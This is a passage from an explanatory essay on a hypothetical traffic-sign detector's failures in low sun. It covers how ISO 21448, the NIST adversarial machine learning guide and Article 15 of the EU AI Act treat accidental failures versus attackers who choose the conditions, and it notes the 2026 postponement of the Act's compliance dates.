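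**Limits on operation.** The developer of the sign detector could switch it off in low sun. The average miss rate would fall from about 3 to 1 in 100,000, and waiting for sunset would no longer help an attacker, but the detector would be off for 2% of encounters. The system would also have to recognise low sun. If it did so 90% of the time, the average miss rate would still be only about 1.2 in 100,000. But an attacker who learned which low-sun scenes the system fails to recognise could wait for one of those, where the miss rate is still 1 in 1,000. An imperfect limit can therefore prevent most accidents but give little protection against an attacker who chooses the conditions.

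### Accident and attack in standards and law

A detector that misses a sign in low sun may be working as designed. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken circuit. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, either from the function's limits or from foreseeable misuse. Low sun is a "triggering condition" in ISO 21448.

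Engineers who apply ISO 21448 sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to reduce the number that are both hazardous and unknown. Searches over weather, light and viewpoint suit this task well if the engineers then estimate how often each failure will occur. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers for road vehicles.

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide that classifies attacks. It doesn't cover failures outside adversarial use. For models that classify or predict, it sorts attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are to disrupt a service, to make the model misperform, or to extract private information. The guide doesn't set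 an acceptable level of risk.

Selecting natural conditions that cause errors has no obvious place in this scheme. Vassilev and colleagues define evasion, the attack that makes a deployed model err, as modifying an input to create an adversarial example that resembles the original. A person who waits for low sun interferes deliberately but does not modify the input. The lamp that keeps a gate closed is also hard to classify. It disrupts a service, but for predictive models the guide discusses disruption mainly as a result of corrupted training or inputs that waste computing power.

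The EU's AI Act covers accidental failures and deliberate attacks in the same article. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Backup and fail-safe plans may contribute to this, so a second sensor or a safe stop could count. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance. It explicitly covers adversarial examples, defined as inputs designed to cause a mistake.

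Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the two paragraphs as separating unintentional causes from deliberate ones. They note that the wording is stricter for unintentional causes, since paragraph 5, which covers deliberate ones, requires only resilience, with measures appropriate to the risks. They suggest this may be because providers have more control over unintentional causes than over attackers. The stricter duty makes some sense even for weather, which providers can't control, because they still decide whether the system runs in conditions such as low sun.

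The next table compares how the three texts would treat each case. The entries for selection and rearrangement are interpretations, because none of the texts uses these categories.

| Conditions arise by | ISO 21448 | NIST guide | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Covers it | Excludes it | Paragraph 4 |
| Selection | Covers the condition, not the attack | No clear place | Probably paragraph 5 |
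| Rearrangement | Covers the condition, not the attack | Evasion, if the change counts as modifying the input | Probably paragraph 5 |
| Optimisation | Excludes it | Evasion | Paragraph 5 |

A company that assigns accidents to its safety team and attacks to its security team could easily overlook selection. The safety team would weight low sun at 2%, and the security team might test only altered images, so neither would report the rate of 1 in 1,000.

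Accuracy figures can hide the same problem. Article 15 requires providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions, but Nolte and colleagues note that it lets providers choose the metric. The maker of the hypothetical detector could truthfully report 99.997% without mentioning the sun. Nolte and colleagues want technical standards and Commission guidelines to specify how providers should choose the metric.

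Those standards are late, and the duty itself has been postponed. High-risk systems were originally due to comply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as certain kinds of biometrics, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. As a rule, systems already on the market by the new dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

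Even after those dates, Article 15 may not apply directly to any of the three systems. Section B of the Act's Annex I lists the EU's approval rules for cars, and products covered by that section are exempt from most of the Act, including Article 15. The Commission must instead take Article 15's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

The European Commission's *Biometrics*, a list of examples, classes the use of a stadium's wall cameras to identify offenders after an incident as high-risk remote identification, but not the use of a camera at the entrance to look for banned people, because visitors actively step in front of it. This distinction is awkward for robustness, since someone who knows where the entrance camera is can prepare a disguise and choose when to arrive. The list also excludes a moderation tool that scans pictures for illegal content from high-risk biometric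 categorisation, because the tool does not sort people by biometric data.

Under the 2026 regulation, a high-risk system that remains within Article 15 counts as meeting that article's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. This rule does not cover robustness, so the provider still has to show that the system works in low sun.
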